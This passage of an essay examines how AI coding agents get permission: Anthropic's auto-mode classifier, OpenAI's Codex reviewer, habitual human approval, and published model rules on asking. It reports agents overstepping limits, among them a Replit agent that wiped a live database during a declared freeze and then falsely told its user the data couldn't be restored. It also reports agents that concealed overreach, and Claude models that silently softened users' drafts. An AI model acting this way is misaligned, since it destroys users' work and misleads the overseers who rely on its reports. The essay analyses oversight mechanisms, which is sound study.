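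A user's approval has a much narrower scope in Codex. If she disagrees with a rejection, she can approve the action herself, but OpenAI limits this to one retry of exactly that action. The reviewer still checks the retry and may reject it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of rejection. Auto mode likewise has some actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. These limits make sense where the code or data belongs to her employer, because she may have no authority to permit the action.

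### Habitual approval

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting a task. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone can't show that, since attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The 39% shows that users are willing to reject what Claude Code proposes. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, while a prompt may concern a single line of code and be the fiftieth that day. But users can also reject a plan to ask for a better one, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

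Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed the same.

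The testers caught 143 dangerous commands, but only six that the classifier had missed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

The testers worked in a mock project and had nothing to lose if it broke, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own code. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. The more important limit is that they had no plans of their own for the project, so no command could go against their wishes. The experiment could therefore test whether people notice danger, but not whether they know what they meant by "old branches", where a real user has an obvious advantage over any classifier.

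Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Users mostly chose their own mode at the time, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Its advantage is that the sessions come from people working on their own projects.

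### The evidence in a click

These figures make it possible to estimate how much a user's answer reveals about whether a command is dangerous. An answer changes the odds of danger by the ratio between how often people give it to dangerous commands and how often they give it to harmless ones. People approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If the 3% rejection rate for ordinary prompts is also the rate for harmless ones, they approve 97% of those. The multipliers for an approval and a rejection are then

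$$\frac{0.864}{0.97} \approx 0.89 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.136}{0.03} \approx 4.5$$

If one command in a hundred is dangerous, the chance that a given command is dangerous falls from 1% to about 0.9% after an approval and rises to about 4.4% after a rejection.

The same calculation works for the beginning and end of a session, and for the classifier:

| Who decides | Rejects dangerous commands | Rejects harmless commands | Approval multiplies the odds of danger by | Rejection multiplies them by |
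|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 13.6% | 3% | 0.89 | 4.5 |
| People, early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.86 | 5.7 |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.98 | 1.7 |
| Auto mode's classifier | 89% | 0.4% | 0.11 | about 220 |

All of these multipliers are rough. For people, the catch rate comes from the testers, but the 3% comes from ordinary Claude Code users. Those users may also be rejecting some commands because they are dangerous, which would put their rejection rate for harmless commands below 3%. The classifier's 0.4% comes from Anthropic's earlier test on its own employees' sessions.

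Even so, the differences are too large to attribute to the data. When someone has already answered 50 prompts, their approval is almost no evidence of whether a command is safe. Their rejections are more informative, just as all the value of asking in the off-switch game came from refusals, but people who approve out of habit rarely reject anything.

The calculation covers only what a user's answer reveals about danger. A user who rejects a harmless command because she would rather do it another way has still withheld permission, and the agent should stop. An approval can also authorise a command without being good evidence that the command is safe. But if she clicked without reading, it is doubtful that she validly consented to any particular command. In that case, replacing her with a classifier loses less than it seems to, because she had mostly stopped giving real permission when prompted.

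### Detecting danger and knowing what was permitted

A command can be dangerous and permitted, or harmless and forbidden:

| | The user permitted it | The user didn't permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Could do serious damage | Deleting shared branches that she listed by name | Deleting shared branches after "clean up old branches" |
| Could do little damage | Running the project's tests when she asks for them | Rewording a file she told the agent to leave alone |

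The 89% figure measures how well the classifier detects danger. In March 2026, Anthropic reported a test that also required it to identify what users had permitted, using 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's actual words as permitting more than they did. One user had written "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for colleagues to review). The agent took this as a reason to force-push, which overwrites the shared version of the work. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the next. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's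 instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

Two further results point to the same weakness. The quick check had missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, so the step-by-step reasoning that correctly approved so many harmless actions also approved some overreaching ones that the quick check had caught. Anthropic also tried a version of the classifier that saw the agent's commands but none of the user's messages. This version missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A model can recognise a destructive command from the command alone, but it needs the user's messages to judge whether she permitted it, and those messages can mislead it.

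Auto-review has the same two tasks. OpenAI designed it to approve some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them. In OpenAI's tests, it rejected 90.3% of artificially generated cases of overreach. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83%, because generated cases may be easier or harder than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recognising both risk and what the user intended, so the error rate may fall as models improve. But better models can't settle every case, because a user may not have decided whether "old branches" includes those on the server.

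Users get less protection against actions that are harmless but that they have forbidden. Auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project folder to the classifier, and Auto-review doesn't check what Codex does inside the sandbox. If a user has told the agent to leave a file there alone, she has to rely on the agent to obey. Skipping these checks is a reasonable way to save effort when she can undo an edit, but it means that both systems check for permission mainly when an action might cause damage.

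Anthropic's test depended on people's objections. Its 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had rejected an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. As more users switch to automatic approval, they will see fewer prompts and reject fewer actions, leaving Anthropic fewer real refusals to test the classifier on. Occasional prompts that users have time to read could supply some refusals, and users would probably pay more attention to them than to the fiftieth prompt in a row.

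Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned permission checks off, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully. The experiment with testers suggests that these careful readers are a small minority. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which seems right.

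### Developers' written rules on asking

The agent can also recognise by itself that it should ask, before any classifier is involved. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both documents cover when to infer what someone wants and when to ask.

OpenAI introduced a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company wants its models to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't address. This gives a model more room to infer, but the new edition also limits what it may do with its inferences. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model may point out that a user might later regret an angry email and help her think it over, but it may not treat its prediction of what she would eventually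 decide as "a decision the user has already made".

That is almost exactly the distinction between hypothetical and actual consent. The new edition also has practical rules, summarised in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The model should keep what a user said apart from what it has inferred about her, and shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference. Inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent pays a user's invoices automatically but checks with her before paying one with changed bank details.

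Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This seems true of the invoice example, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and almost anyone would ask. A harder case would be an invoice from the usual supplier for 8% more than last month's.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which plays a large part in training the company's models, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to do it the user's way. Waiting for an answer can cause delays during long tasks, so the constitution says Claude should look for ways to ask without stopping work, or make choices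 that people can reverse. It adds that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

The documents mostly agree, though the Model Spec is more explicit that an accurate prediction doesn't replace a decision. Mowshowitz sees a broader difference in approach, with OpenAI relying on principles of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. Rules are easier to check, but a model with good judgment might better handle the higher invoice, which no rule mentions. The Model Spec's principle about controlling side effects is a default that users can change, so they can ask for fewer questions.

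Neither company's models reliably follow their document. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. He counted how often a model weakened or changed what the user had asked for without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When he challenged 65 of Claude's changes, Claude admitted to substituting its own judgment in about three quarters of them.

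These were drafts, which a user can still correct, rather than actions that needed permission. But a model that softens a contract without telling the user replaces her instruction with its own view of what she should want, and she may not notice until the other party has signed. The highest rates belong to models trained on a document that tells them to do things the user's way, which suggests that writing such a rule is much easier than training a model to follow it.

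### When the user has already said no

Agents sometimes act against their users' wishes even when those wishes are clear. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR found 18 of the cases in its own evaluations and most of the others in companies' published reports. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld worse ones.

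The best-known example of an agent overriding an explicit refusal dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and describing the process in public posts. He had declared a freeze on all changes and repeatedly told the agent, partly in capital letters, to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

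When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing what looked like an empty database. This is weak evidence of why it ran the command, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the real cause was. But it shows how a prediction of Lemkin's wishes could have gone wrong. Most people would want an agent to repair a broken database, and a model might well have predicted that Lemkin would too. He had already ruled out such reasoning by reserving every change for himself in writing, so nobody had to infer what he had permitted.

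A reviewer that read Lemkin's messages would probably have noticed the freeze and blocked the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced a simpler remedy, separating the database the agent works on from the live one. He also promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change any code. Separate databases protect the live data even if the agent misreads or ignores a user's instructions, much as Carey's fixed shutdown rule works without the machine's agreement. The agent can access the live data only if the user decides to allow it.
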